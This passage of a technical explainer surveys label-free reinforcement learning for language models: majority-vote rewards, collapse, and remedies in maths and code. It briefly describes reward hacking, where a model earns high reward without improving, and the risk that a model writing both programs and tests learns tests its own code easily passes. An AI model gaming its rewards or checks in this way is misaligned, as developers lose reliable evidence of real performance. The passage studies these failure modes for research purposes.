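He and colleagues call this sharpening, because training moves probability towards responses the model already favoured and adds no new information. The right answer started only five points behind, but the reward is all or nothing, so the size of the lead doesn't affect it. If the right answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, the same arithmetic would have taken the right answer to 97%.

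Training undermines the premise that errors scatter, as the table's last column shows. As probability moves to the favourite answer, the scattered wrong answers that produce Zuo and colleagues' "lucky hits" disappear. The share of correct rewards on this question falls from 25% to 1%, even though the vote becomes almost unanimous.

Real training takes many small steps, each covering only part of a full update. He and colleagues prove that the favourite's probability still converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every step makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result and described the outcome as reward hacking when the favourite is wrong. The model then earns a high reward without getting better at the task the reward was meant to measure.

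The second update in the table also assumes that the penalty is measured from the newly trained model, as it is between rounds of ScPO. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, points out that a fixed reference gives a different result. With a fixed reference, repeating the exact optimisation returns the same distribution, so the example would stop at 83% and 10%. The correct minority still loses most of its probability in the first update, but later updates don't reduce it further.

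In practice, a fixed reference may offer little protection, because the penalty is often tiny. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed reference with $\beta = 0.001$. Taken at face value, the formula then multiplies the odds by $e^{1000}$, so one full update would take the favourite to almost exactly 100%.

He and colleagues also observed sharpening on single problems. They trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a reward based on confidence rather than votes. In 22 cases, the model's most probable response stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. In the other three, the most probable response changed between right and wrong.

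### The rise and the fall

Longer runs of training on votes look worse than they would from sharpening alone, which would help on questions where the model's most common answer is right, hurt where it is wrong, and then stop. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, the vote reward at first matched, and sometimes beat, gold labels on three sets of competition problems. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. This is called collapse, in which the model's own reward rises as its outputs become uniform and their quality drops.

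The team then tuned four training settings for each of five rewards based on votes or confidence. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting declined more slowly.

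He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable once training goes beyond what the model already knows, although their results varied somewhat between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from worked reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct for the whole run. That share fell to almost zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for a base Llama model.

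Rahman and colleagues also found that only models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting, on both mathematics and science. The others failed, sometimes after a temporary gain. First training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning prevented this failure, but training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not.

They attribute the difference to faithfulness, by which they mean whether the written steps support the final answer. They measured faithfulness using another language model as a judge, with only a small human check, so the explanation is less well supported than the result, though it fits what collapsed models write.

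One of them was Qwen2.5-3B, which Rahman and colleagues trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, its final answer to every question was 0. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then answered 0. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Each sample earned the full reward because all the samples agreed.

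This state is also hard to leave, because GRPO provides no training signal when the vote is unanimous. Only the penalty for drifting pulls the model back towards 68.4 grams, and its weight here was 0.001.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, saw the same pattern in other models. As accuracy fell, each training batch contained fewer different final answers, until the model gave the same answer to the questions in batch after batch. After ten passes through the data, a model trained on votes had near-zero accuracy and almost complete agreement.

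### Small training sets and early warnings

Collapse depends partly on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. trained for 600 steps on each of several random subsets, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Performance stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs on 32 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

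Training on wrong majority answers did little damage when the problem set was small. In one run, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems went up. They suggest that the model memorises a few isolated answers without changing how it handles other problems. In support, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32.

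This would explain why TTRL, which trains on the questions of a single benchmark, often looks safer than training on a large collection. AIME 2024, for example, has only 30 problems. But training on a small benchmark can still fail. Yan and colleagues report that on Minerva, which has 272 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at 14.5% with TTRL before its performance broke down. When Ye and colleagues trained a small Llama model directly on test questions, majority voting lowered its average score from 36.9 to 35.1.

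He and colleagues also use the timing of collapse to compare models. They define the model collapse step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the gold ones. In the worked example, the second full update brings the model almost to that point. A model that lasts longer should have started with better-founded preferences. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with gold labels. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Training them all on gold labels took 5.6 times as many tokens as the whole test.

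Seven models is a small sample. The indicator also requires gold labels, although He et al. say it does not, because checking whether a reward matches the gold reward requires knowing the right answer. Only the training can be done without labels. A developer who has none would need a substitute for the indicator, such as the number of different answers the model still gives.

### Why wrong votes can still teach something

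The arithmetic of sharpening treats each question separately, but a training step combines many questions into one change to shared parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this difference matters. They estimate that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from the others in the batch.

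A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong votes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong majority and $B$ the number of questions in the batch. Wilson and colleagues show that the misdirection $R_\perp$, the sideways error in the update relative to the size of the gold-label update, satisfies

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

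Here $s_e$ is the typical size of one question's error, and $s_g$ is the typical size of its gold-label contribution. The important quantities are $\rho_e$, which measures how much the errors of different questions point in the same direction, and $\rho_g$, which measures the same for their gold-label contributions.

Suppose half of the majorities are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to a value the team measured. If the errors have nothing in common ($\rho_e = 0$), the misdirection is 29% of the size of the gold-label update for a batch of 256 questions and 10% for a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as closely aligned as the gold-label contributions ($\rho_e = \rho_g$), the misdirection is 54% for the smaller batch and still 50% for the larger one.

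The measurements support the optimistic case. In five models, the errors of majority voting were about as unrelated to each other as the effects of a random reward. After a correction for sampling noise, the updates from votes and from gold labels pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but training on the whole batch still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

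Wilson and colleagues then tested the theory by corrupting gold labels. Flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it.

This helps to explain how training on 32 wrong majorities could improve results on other problems, but it doesn't reduce the danger of collapse. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, training with gold labels still gave better results, and they expect votes to fail when questions share errors. A model that starts to answer 0 to everything makes the same error on every question, so its errors would no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues also warn against returning to the same questions until errors build up. That warning is hard to reconcile with the stability He and colleagues saw on 32 problems,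 which their model revisited hundreds of times.

The theory suggests that developers should look at whether wrong votes agree with each other, rather than how many votes are wrong, but measuring that agreement requires gold labels.

### Abstaining when the vote is weak

Several groups have changed the training method to prevent collapse. The three methods below all begin with a vote, so they need final answers that a program can find and match. Only the method that uses formal proofs also needs an outside check of correctness.

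Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, withholds the positive reward unless the top answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. The example with 40% and 35% would fail because the lead is too small. This rule matters because GRPO reinforces each majority response more strongly when the majority is smaller. When only two of 64 samples agree, each of those two gets an advantage of about 5.6.

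SCRL also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. An answer counts as rare if it gets less than 12.5% of the votes, and as uncertain if the responses that led to it have at least average per-token uncertainty. The idea is that wrong answers are easier to identify than right ones when the votes are scattered. Without these penalties, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, compared with 8.4% with the full method and 2.6% with TTRL.

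Those AIME differences amount to one or two problems. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are more convincing. With 32 samples per question, SCRL reached 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for TTRL. It also reached 41.6% on Minerva, where TTRL had broken down. On two easier mathematics sets, the methods scored within about a point of each other.

For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did slightly worse than TTRL on Minerva, at 29.5% against 31.6%. Yan and colleagues think equivalent answers in different forms split the vote there, so SCRL abstained too often. Abstaining also cannot help when the model is consistently wrong, because an answer with 83% of the votes passes both thresholds whether or not it is correct.

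### Hiding the answer from the update

In the sugar question, the model's reasoning was right and only its final answer was wrong, which suggests another approach. Ye and colleagues' method, OM-GRPO, still calculates rewards from the final answers but leaves the answer tokens out of the update. Training can make the reasoning that leads to a popular answer more probable, but it cannot directly teach the model to write 0 at the end.

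Their measurements support the idea that training on answer tokens causes the collapse. Under ordinary majority voting, the model's probabilities for answer tokens drifted from the starting model much faster than those for reasoning tokens. Collapse returned when they removed the mask from OM-GRPO. With partial masks, training was stable when answer tokens had a quarter of their usual weight in the update, declined gradually at half, and collapsed rapidly at three quarters.

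OM-GRPO also rewards each answer in proportion to its share of the votes, and collects extra votes by showing the model pairs of its own solutions and asking for a short final answer. Drawing more samples was not a substitute for these extra votes. With the mask but without the extra votes, going from 8 samples to 64 made training about five times slower and left the average score almost unchanged, at 34.4.

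The mask blocks one shortcut, but it doesn't change which answer wins the vote. If a model's reasoning regularly leads to 48 in the shirt problem, OM-GRPO can still strengthen that reasoning. The method also needs a marked final answer to mask, and in an essay or a story it is unclear which tokens those would be.

### Letting a proof decide

The most direct remedy is to check the most common answer before rewarding it. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A separate system translates the problem and the most common answer among the model's samples into a formal statement and looks for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the samples with that answer earn a reward of 1. Only one answer per question has to be checked, which limits the computation needed.

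A failed check can mean that the answer is wrong or that the system did not find a proof. When a check fails, JURY-RL gives the majority answer a very small penalty and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose four of eight samples give one answer, three give another and one gives a third. Each of the four gets an advantage of about −0.02, each of the three gets +0.84 and the single one gets −2.42. This helps if the runner-up is correct, but JURY-RL has not checked that answer.

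The results depend heavily on what is rewarded when no proof is found. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the majority answer in those cases, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2 over nine benchmarks, well below the 41.4 it reached with plain majority voting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 4.4% before training to zero, although it did very well on school word problems. One possible reason is that majority answers without a proof are wrong more often, and this version rewards them in full.

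JURY-RL and OM-GRPO were tested on the same three models and nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. These are the average scores:

| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
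| Gold labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Both methods perform nearly as well as training on gold labels. The gap between them and majority voting would probably be wider after longer training, because Ye and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose the best checkpoint for methods that later collapsed. A developer without labels could not choose checkpoints this way.

Even the formal check makes mistakes. On the training problems, it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. A language model acting as judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. Chen and colleagues trace the formal check's errors mainly to the translation into formal language, since Lean can confirm a proof of a statement that doesn't match the original question.

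Proof can reject a wrong answer that every sample agrees on, which neither abstaining nor masking can do. But it applies to fewer tasks than the other remedies, because someone must be able to state the problem formally. Chen and colleagues limit JURY-RL to domains where a machine can check the answer. These include much of mathematics but exclude most tasks that lack gold labels, such as giving advice or writing fiction.

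## Code: comparing what programs do

Few programs come with a formal proof, but anyone can run them. Two programs written for the same task almost never have the same text, though they may return the same output for every input. Software can count how many programs agree in this way.

The shirt problem can be turned into a programming task that asks for the original price, given a sale price and a percentage discount. One program divides the sale price by 1 minus the discount. Another multiplies it by 100 and divides by 100 minus the percentage. Both return 50 for a sale price of 40 and a discount of 20%. A third program, whose text may look much like the others, increases the sale price by the discount percentage and returns 48.

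Comparing the embeddings of two programs' text doesn't reliably show whether they behave the same. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) points out that changing < to <= barely alters a program's embedding but can change its output on every test. Two programs with different variable names and structure can have very different embeddings and still behave identically.

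### The test oracle problem

Testing a program requires an input and the correct output for it. A model can easily write an input such as "40 at 20%" without knowing how to undo a discount, but finding the correct output requires solving the problem for that input. Software engineers call a source of correct outputs a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the test oracle problem.

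Without special training, models often get a test's expected output wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write tests, each with an input and an expected output. Only 28.6% of its tests were correct on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, and 18.9% on problems from the site CodeForces. A model twice the size reached 35.7% and 20.7%.

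Execution-based agreement requires test inputs but not their correct outputs. A developer samples several programs, runs them all on the same inputs and presumes that the most common output for each input is correct. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used this method to choose among 64 programs per problem, picking the one whose outputs matched the others' most often. For a small Qwen3 model, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 30.8% for an average single program to 41.2%. The inputs came from the benchmark, so a developer who has to generate them might see a smaller gain.

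Disagreement between programs is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong, provided that only one output is correct. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses this to prove a lower bound on a model's error rate, and reports that disagreement exposes more than two thirds of incorrect programs. The rest can go undetected because no sampled program contradicts them. Correct programs can also disagree when a task accepts several outputs, such as any ordering of a list. This was true of seven of the 219 LiveCodeBench tasks that Ravuri and Amarasinghe examined.

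Agreement also depends on which inputs the programs receive. With a discount of 0%, all three programs above return the sale price. If two programs differ on a share $\delta$ of possible inputs, the chance that $m$ random inputs all miss the difference is

$$(1 - \delta)^m$$

If two programs behave differently on 1% of inputs, testing them on ten random inputs misses the difference 90% of the time, and testing them on 500 misses it 0.7% of the time.

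In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well agreement between programs predicts correctness when the model writes its own inputs. They used about ten inputs per problem and scored each program by the share of inputs on which it returned the most common output. On LiveCodeBench, programs that scored 0.5 or less failed the hidden tests 92.0% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 91.3% for Qwen3-8B. Programs that returned the most common output on every input still failed 44.2% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 51.9% for Qwen3-8B.

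About 74% of all the programs from these two models failed, so full agreement makes a program much more likely to be right, though the chance is still close to 50%.

### ConSelf: choosing problems by how much the programs disagree

*Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) uses this kind of agreement to build preference pairs. Its method, ConSelf, resembles ScPO but compares program outputs instead of final answers. The researchers took 19,764 problems from TACO, a public collection of programming tasks, kept the test inputs and discarded the solutions and expected outputs.

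For each problem, the model writes three short observations, such as a likely pitfall or a possible strategy. It then writes five programs guided by each observation, 15 in all. This gives more variety than repeating one prompt. ConSelf runs the programs and groups them together only if their outputs match on every input.

Suppose ten programs for the discount task fall into groups of six, three and one:

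| What the programs do | Programs | 40 at 20% | 90 at 10% | 25 at 0% | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the share that remains | 6 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Add the discount back on | 3 | 48 | 99 | 25 | 0.53 |
| Take the discount off again | 1 | 32 | 81 | 25 | 0.40 |

ConSelf measures the spread with what Zhang and colleagues call code semantic entropy. If $K$ programs run without crashing and group $j$ contains $n_j$ of them, it is

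$$H = -\sum_j \frac{n_j}{K} \log \frac{n_j}{K}$$

For the ten programs, this gives

$$H = -(0.6 \log 0.6 + 0.3 \log 0.3 + 0.1 \log 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten programs behaved alike and 2.30 if all ten behaved differently.

ConSelf drops problems with zero or very high entropy. At zero entropy, all the programs behave the same way, so there is nothing to compare. At very high entropy, the model probably has no reliable approach, so the most common behaviour means little. Zhang and colleagues rescale the entropies so that the highest in the dataset is 1, then discard problems above a cut-off. If 2.30 were the highest, the discount problem would score 0.39. It would be kept under the cut-off of 0.55 they used for Qwen2.5-Coder but discarded under the 0.3 they used for two weaker models.

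For each remaining problem, ConSelf scores each program by the share of programs that return the same output as it does, averaged over the inputs. In the example, programs in the largest group score $(0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.73$. ConSelf then pairs the highest-scoring program, as the preferred one, with up to three lower-scoring programs and multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the preferred program's score.

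This weight is cruder than ScPO's. Including the input with a 0% discount raises the weight from 0.60 to 0.73, although that input cannot distinguish any of the programs. The weight also does not depend on how well the rejected program did. If the groups had five, four and one programs, a pair from the two largest groups would still get a weight of 0.67, while a weight based on the margin, like ScPO's, would be 0.1.

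The table shows the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, across several benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | ConSelf without the filter | ConSelf with equal weights | Full ConSelf | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 34.52 | 33.89 | 34.75 | 35.66 | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 61.58 | 61.02 | 62.23 | 63.26 | 2.73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.56 | 72.25 | 73.58 | 74.39 | 3.95% |

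The gains of 2.73% to 3.95% are relative to the starting scores and amount to between 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from filtering the problems. Without the filter, two of the three models ended up worse than they began.

Zhang and colleagues used the correct outputs, for analysis only, to check how the filter changed DeepSeek-Coder's training pairs. With little filtering, the preferred program was right and the rejected one wrong in only about 15% of pairs. With the strictest cut-off, the share was over 60%, but so few pairs remained that the trained model did worse than with a cut-off of 0.3. ScPO's vote threshold involved the same trade-off between the accuracy and number of pairs.

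ConSelf uses some outside data. The inputs come from an existing dataset, and Zhang and colleagues used TACO's labelled test set to choose the cut-off for each model.

### Rewarding the majority or penalising the outliers

Launer and colleagues adapted TTRL to code by rewarding programs whose outputs match the consensus on every input. One version uses the outputs of the most representative program as the consensus. The other uses the most common output for each input, so the consensus may not match any single program's outputs.

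Accuracy on half of LiveCodeBench rose from 31.6% to 34.5% after the model was trained on the other half. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the gain could be due to chance. When the model was trained on the whole benchmark, single-program accuracy rose more clearly, from 30.8% to 36.9%. But the share of problems for which at least one of 64 programs was right fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, and voting among the model's programs worked no better than before training.

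As with ScPO, the training seems to give single attempts part of the benefit of voting, but it makes correct programs that the model rarely writes harder to find. Launer and colleagues think the "lucky hits" that helped TTRL in mathematics are less common in code, because their models often agreed on wrong programs.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar loss with their own score. Directly rewarding agreement raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 26.0% to 27.8%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9%.

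Their alternative, ERPO, relies on low agreement because it was the more reliable signal. It ranks the programs for each problem by agreement and trains only on the bottom half. Most of these programs have negative advantages, so training makes them less likely without directly reinforcing the majority. Penalties alone made the model's output increasingly random until training broke down, so ERPO also penalises randomness above a fixed limit.

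With ERPO, Qwen3-4B solved 36.7% of problems with one attempt and 46.3% with 16. Training on the problems' example tests, which include correct outputs, gave 33.8% and 35.4%. ERPO also raised average single-attempt accuracy on three other programming benchmarks from 13.8% to 25.4%.

This is much better than rewarding the majority, but the result may depend on how hard the problems are. When three quarters of all programs are wrong, a penalty for unusual behaviour will mostly apply to wrong programs. On problems the model usually gets right, the majority would be a safer target, so there would be less reason to ignore it.

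### ZeroCoder: programs and tests that check each other

Models can also write the expected outputs themselves, and training can try to improve those tests along with the programs. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, train one model in two roles: a coder that writes programs and a tester that writes complete tests. For each problem, the model writes eight programs and eight tests, and ZeroCoder runs every program against every test. The results form a matrix like this smaller one:

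| Program | 40 at 20% gives 50 | 25 at 0% gives 25 | 40 at 20% gives 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides by the remaining share | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B: the same, written differently | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C: adds the discount back on | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D: takes the discount off again | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The last test is wrong, but ZeroCoder has no oracle to detect this, so it uses a selection rule to choose a consensus set of programs that are probably right. The simplest rule counts passed tests, which here leaves A, B and C tied at two each. Another rule, CodeT, groups programs that pass the same tests and also considers the size of each group, so it would choose A and B. A third, $\mathcal{B}^4$, estimates which programs and tests are correct using fixed assumptions, such as how rarely a wrong program passes a wrong test.

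Programs in the consensus set earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The reward for a test $t$ has three parts:

$$r_t = r_{\text{agree}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{mutant}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The first part is 1 if a program drawn at random from the consensus set passes the test. The last part is −1 if the test cannot run and 0 otherwise. The middle part discourages trivial tests. Software makes small changes to the chosen program, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus, and $r_{\text{mutant}}$ is the share of the altered programs (mutants) that fail the test. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training.

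Suppose the only mutant of B divides by 100 plus the percentage. It returns 33.33 for 40 at 20%, so the first test in the table catches it and earns $1 + \lambda$. The second test misses the mutant and earns 1, because adding 0 is the same as subtracting 0.

However, the formula can reward wrong tests. The consensus programs and the mutant all fail the third test, which is wrong. As Fan and colleagues write the formula, that test still receives $\lambda$, at least as much as the correct but weak second test. This may be one reason why tests became less accurate in some runs. With three of four selection rules, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's tests on LiveCodeBench fell from 84.4% to between 68% and 75%, while the share of mutants they caught roughly tripled, from 6.2% to about 20%.

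ZeroCoder also filters problems before training. If every program passes the same tests, or every program fails everything, the matrix can't be used to tell the programs apart. Fan and colleagues measured the variety of patterns by the rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of rows with none a combination of the others, and kept only problems with a rank of at least 2. This left between 990 and 1,396 of 5,000 problems, depending on the model.

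Without labels, ZeroCoder raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average programming score from 34.7% to 39.8% with the best of four selection rules, which the paper gives as a relative gain of 14.5%. The other three rules reached 35.1% to 36.3%, and a developer would need labelled problems to know which rule to choose. Across all four rules and three models, the average relative gain was 8.6%.

Training the model to write better tests seems to matter. When Fan and colleagues skipped this training and only rewarded programs for passing tests the model wrote, its programming score fell below the starting level, to 31.1% with a fixed set of tests and 32.9% with new tests at each step.

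### A selection rule that stops fitting

A selection rule that works at the start of training can become less accurate as the model changes, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. For example, a rule that assumes most tests are reliable may select incorrect programs if the tester begins to write harder but less accurate tests. They found that, with fixed rules, the share of selected programs that failed the official tests fluctuated and sometimes rose during training.

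ZeroCoder's remedy uses ten labelled problems, each with a reference solution and correct tests. Before every training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems. ZeroCoder then tries 80 settings of the $\mathcal{B}^4$ rule and keeps the one that most often selects a correct program.

With this adjustment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 42.2%, a relative gain of 21.6%. Training with labels on every problem reached 43.2%. Across three models, the average gain was 18.8%. The ten problems also supplied some correct rewards, but training with fixed rules also used those rewards and reached only 35.0% to 37.4%, so most of the benefit seems to come from adjusting the rule.

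These figures are somewhat noisy. The best fixed rule scored 39.8% without any labels but 37.1% with the ten labelled problems, and more information should not have made it worse. Differences of two or three points between single runs therefore deserve little weight. The adjusted rule's 4.8-point lead over the best fixed rule with the same labels is more convincing.

Rewarding tests for catching mutants was also important, despite the weakness in the formula. Without that reward, the adjusted version scored only 35.3%, barely above the starting model, compared with 42.2% with it.

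### The labels behind CURE's tester

CURE (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came before ZeroCoder and also trains one model to write both programs and tests. It needs no reference solutions, so the paper correctly describes it as working without ground-truth code. But every training problem comes with correct tests, and both rewards depend on them.

CURE rewards a program by the number of correct tests it passes. It also uses these tests to separate right programs from wrong ones, and then scores the tests the model writes against both groups. A test that accepts every right program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects, while a test that rejects any right program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

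Of the ten discount programs, the six right ones pass the test that expects 50 and the four wrong ones fail it, so the test earns 4. All ten pass the test with a 0% discount, which earns 0. The right programs fail the test that expects 48 and three wrong ones pass it, so it earns −3. Unlike ZeroCoder, CURE can penalise this test because it uses information about which programs are right.

The reward comes from an analysis of when self-written tests can identify the better program. Let $p$ be the chance that a test is correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If right programs pass all correct tests and fail all wrong ones, adding more tests favours the right program as long as

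$$\mu = p(1 - a) - (1 - p)b > 0$$

Suppose only 30% of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests. If wrong programs also pass 15% of the wrong tests, $\mu$ is 0.075, so the tests are useful even though most of them are wrong. If they pass 30% of the wrong tests, $\mu$ is −0.03, and adding tests makes a wrong program more likely to win. The tests' usefulness therefore depends on how often their mistakes match the programs' mistakes.

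Across two Qwen2.5 models, CURE raised the accuracy of tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of single programs by 5.3 points. Wang, Yang and colleagues then used a tester trained with CURE to reward a different model, without giving that model any labelled tests. The model improved about as much as it did with labelled tests. They describe this as label-free reinforcement learning, but the tester had learned from labels. The experiment therefore shows that a trained tester can be reused, but doesn't show that a model can develop one by itself. They leave training with no labels at all for future work.

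A single model that writes both the programs and the tests might also learn to write tests that its own programs pass easily. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a particular danger when the tester can read the programs, and therefore trains two models with opposing rewards. The coder's reward rises when its programs pass tests, and the tester's rises when they fail. On the smallest model used, this gave an average programming score of 56.95%, compared with 55.88% for one model in both roles and 56.23% for training on human-written tests.

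Opposing rewards create a new problem, because the easiest way for the test writer to make a program fail is to write a test that expects the wrong output. Code-A1 prevents this by running every test against a reference solution and correcting the expected output when it is wrong. It therefore depends on labels even more directly than CURE does.

### When the programs share a misreading

Suppose the request for the discount program says only "undo the discount", and six of ten programs add the percentage back onto the sale price. Three programs divide correctly, and one takes the discount off again. The group sizes are unchanged, so the entropy is still 0.90. ConSelf would mark one of the six wrong programs as preferred and give the pair the same weight of 0.73. Testing more inputs would not help, because the six programs apply the same wrong rule to every input.

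Self-written tests may not help either. If the model interprets the request the same way when it writes the tests, they will require 48, and the wrong programs will pass. In CURE's analysis, this corresponds to a high value of $b$.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe found mistakes of this kind in practice. They sampled many programs per task, grouped them by their outputs and returned a program only if the largest group was big enough. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, four wrong programs from GPT-4o passed this threshold, and all four came from misunderstanding the request. When the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each of these requests, the model produced correct programs with high agreement. Running the programs had not revealed what was missing from the requests, so a person who knew what the task required had to supply it.

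The largest group can be wrong even when the specification is clear. On 14 of the 219 LiveCodeBench tasks, this happened because many programs overlooked a stated constraint and agreed with one another. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe removed these tasks, the share of tasks that the method could answer correctly while keeping its error rate to at most 1% rose from 25% to 39%.

Using more than one model gives some protection against misreading the task. Ravuri and Amarasinghe combined programs from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and report that one model's programs sometimes converged on a flawed interpretation that the other's did not share. The combined vote then tended to be too weak for the method to return an answer. A model that trains only on its own programs lacks this protection.

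### What the outputs leave out

A program can give correct outputs and still be too slow. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's LiveCodeBench tasks, this was the most common remaining failure: on 52 of the 219 tasks, the approach was valid but took too long. A timer can detect this, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe suggest asking the model for faster versions and accepting one only if its outputs still match. Comparing outputs would then protect correctness while the model is rewarded for speed.

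Readability has no equivalent measurement. Two discount programs may return identical results even though one has clear names and a short explanation and the other is full of unnecessary steps. ConSelf would put them in the same group and give them the same score. If the second program were the winner, training would make it more likely. The benchmarks in these studies score programs by the tests they pass, so their results don't show whether training made the code easier or harder to maintain. Xu and colleagues also point out that they tested only competition-style problems, not whole software projects, where maintenance matters more.

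Comparing what programs do can reveal some security flaws, but only on inputs that trigger them. For example, suppose a program looks up a customer by name in a database. An unsafe version pastes the name directly into the database command, so an attacker can type a fragment of a command instead of a name and receive every customer's record. On ordinary names, the safe and unsafe versions return the same results, so they end up in the same group.

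Adding the attacker's input would separate the safe programs from the unsafe ones, but it would not show which are better. If seven of ten programs were unsafe, those seven would return every record and the three safe ones would return nothing. The method would treat the leak as the correct output and train the model away from the safe programs. To prevent that, someone has to specify that the program should return nothing for this input, which is the test oracle problem again.

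## Free-form answers: comparing what texts mean

Two explanations, translations or summaries may mean the same thing without having a sentence in common. Software can't run them and compare their outputs, as it can with programs, so a developer who wants to measure their agreement has to compare their meanings instead of looking for exact matches.

One formula covers most of the replacements. Sample $N$ responses to a prompt, choose a function $u$ that measures how well one response matches another, and give each response its average:

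$$s(y_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j)$$

If $u$ is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, $s(y_i)$ is the share of the vote that ScPO uses. Choosing the response with the highest score is called minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique from statistics and machine translation. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* that the other samples stand in for a reference answer that nobody has written, and that the response with the most agreement is good only if $u$ reflects what people value.

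### Asking a model which response fits best

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the sampled responses into one prompt and had a language model pick the most consistent one, so they didn't need to define $u$. In one of their examples, the question asks for a list of names and no two responses give the same list, so a vote by exact match would be a tie. The model picks the response whose names appear most often in the others.

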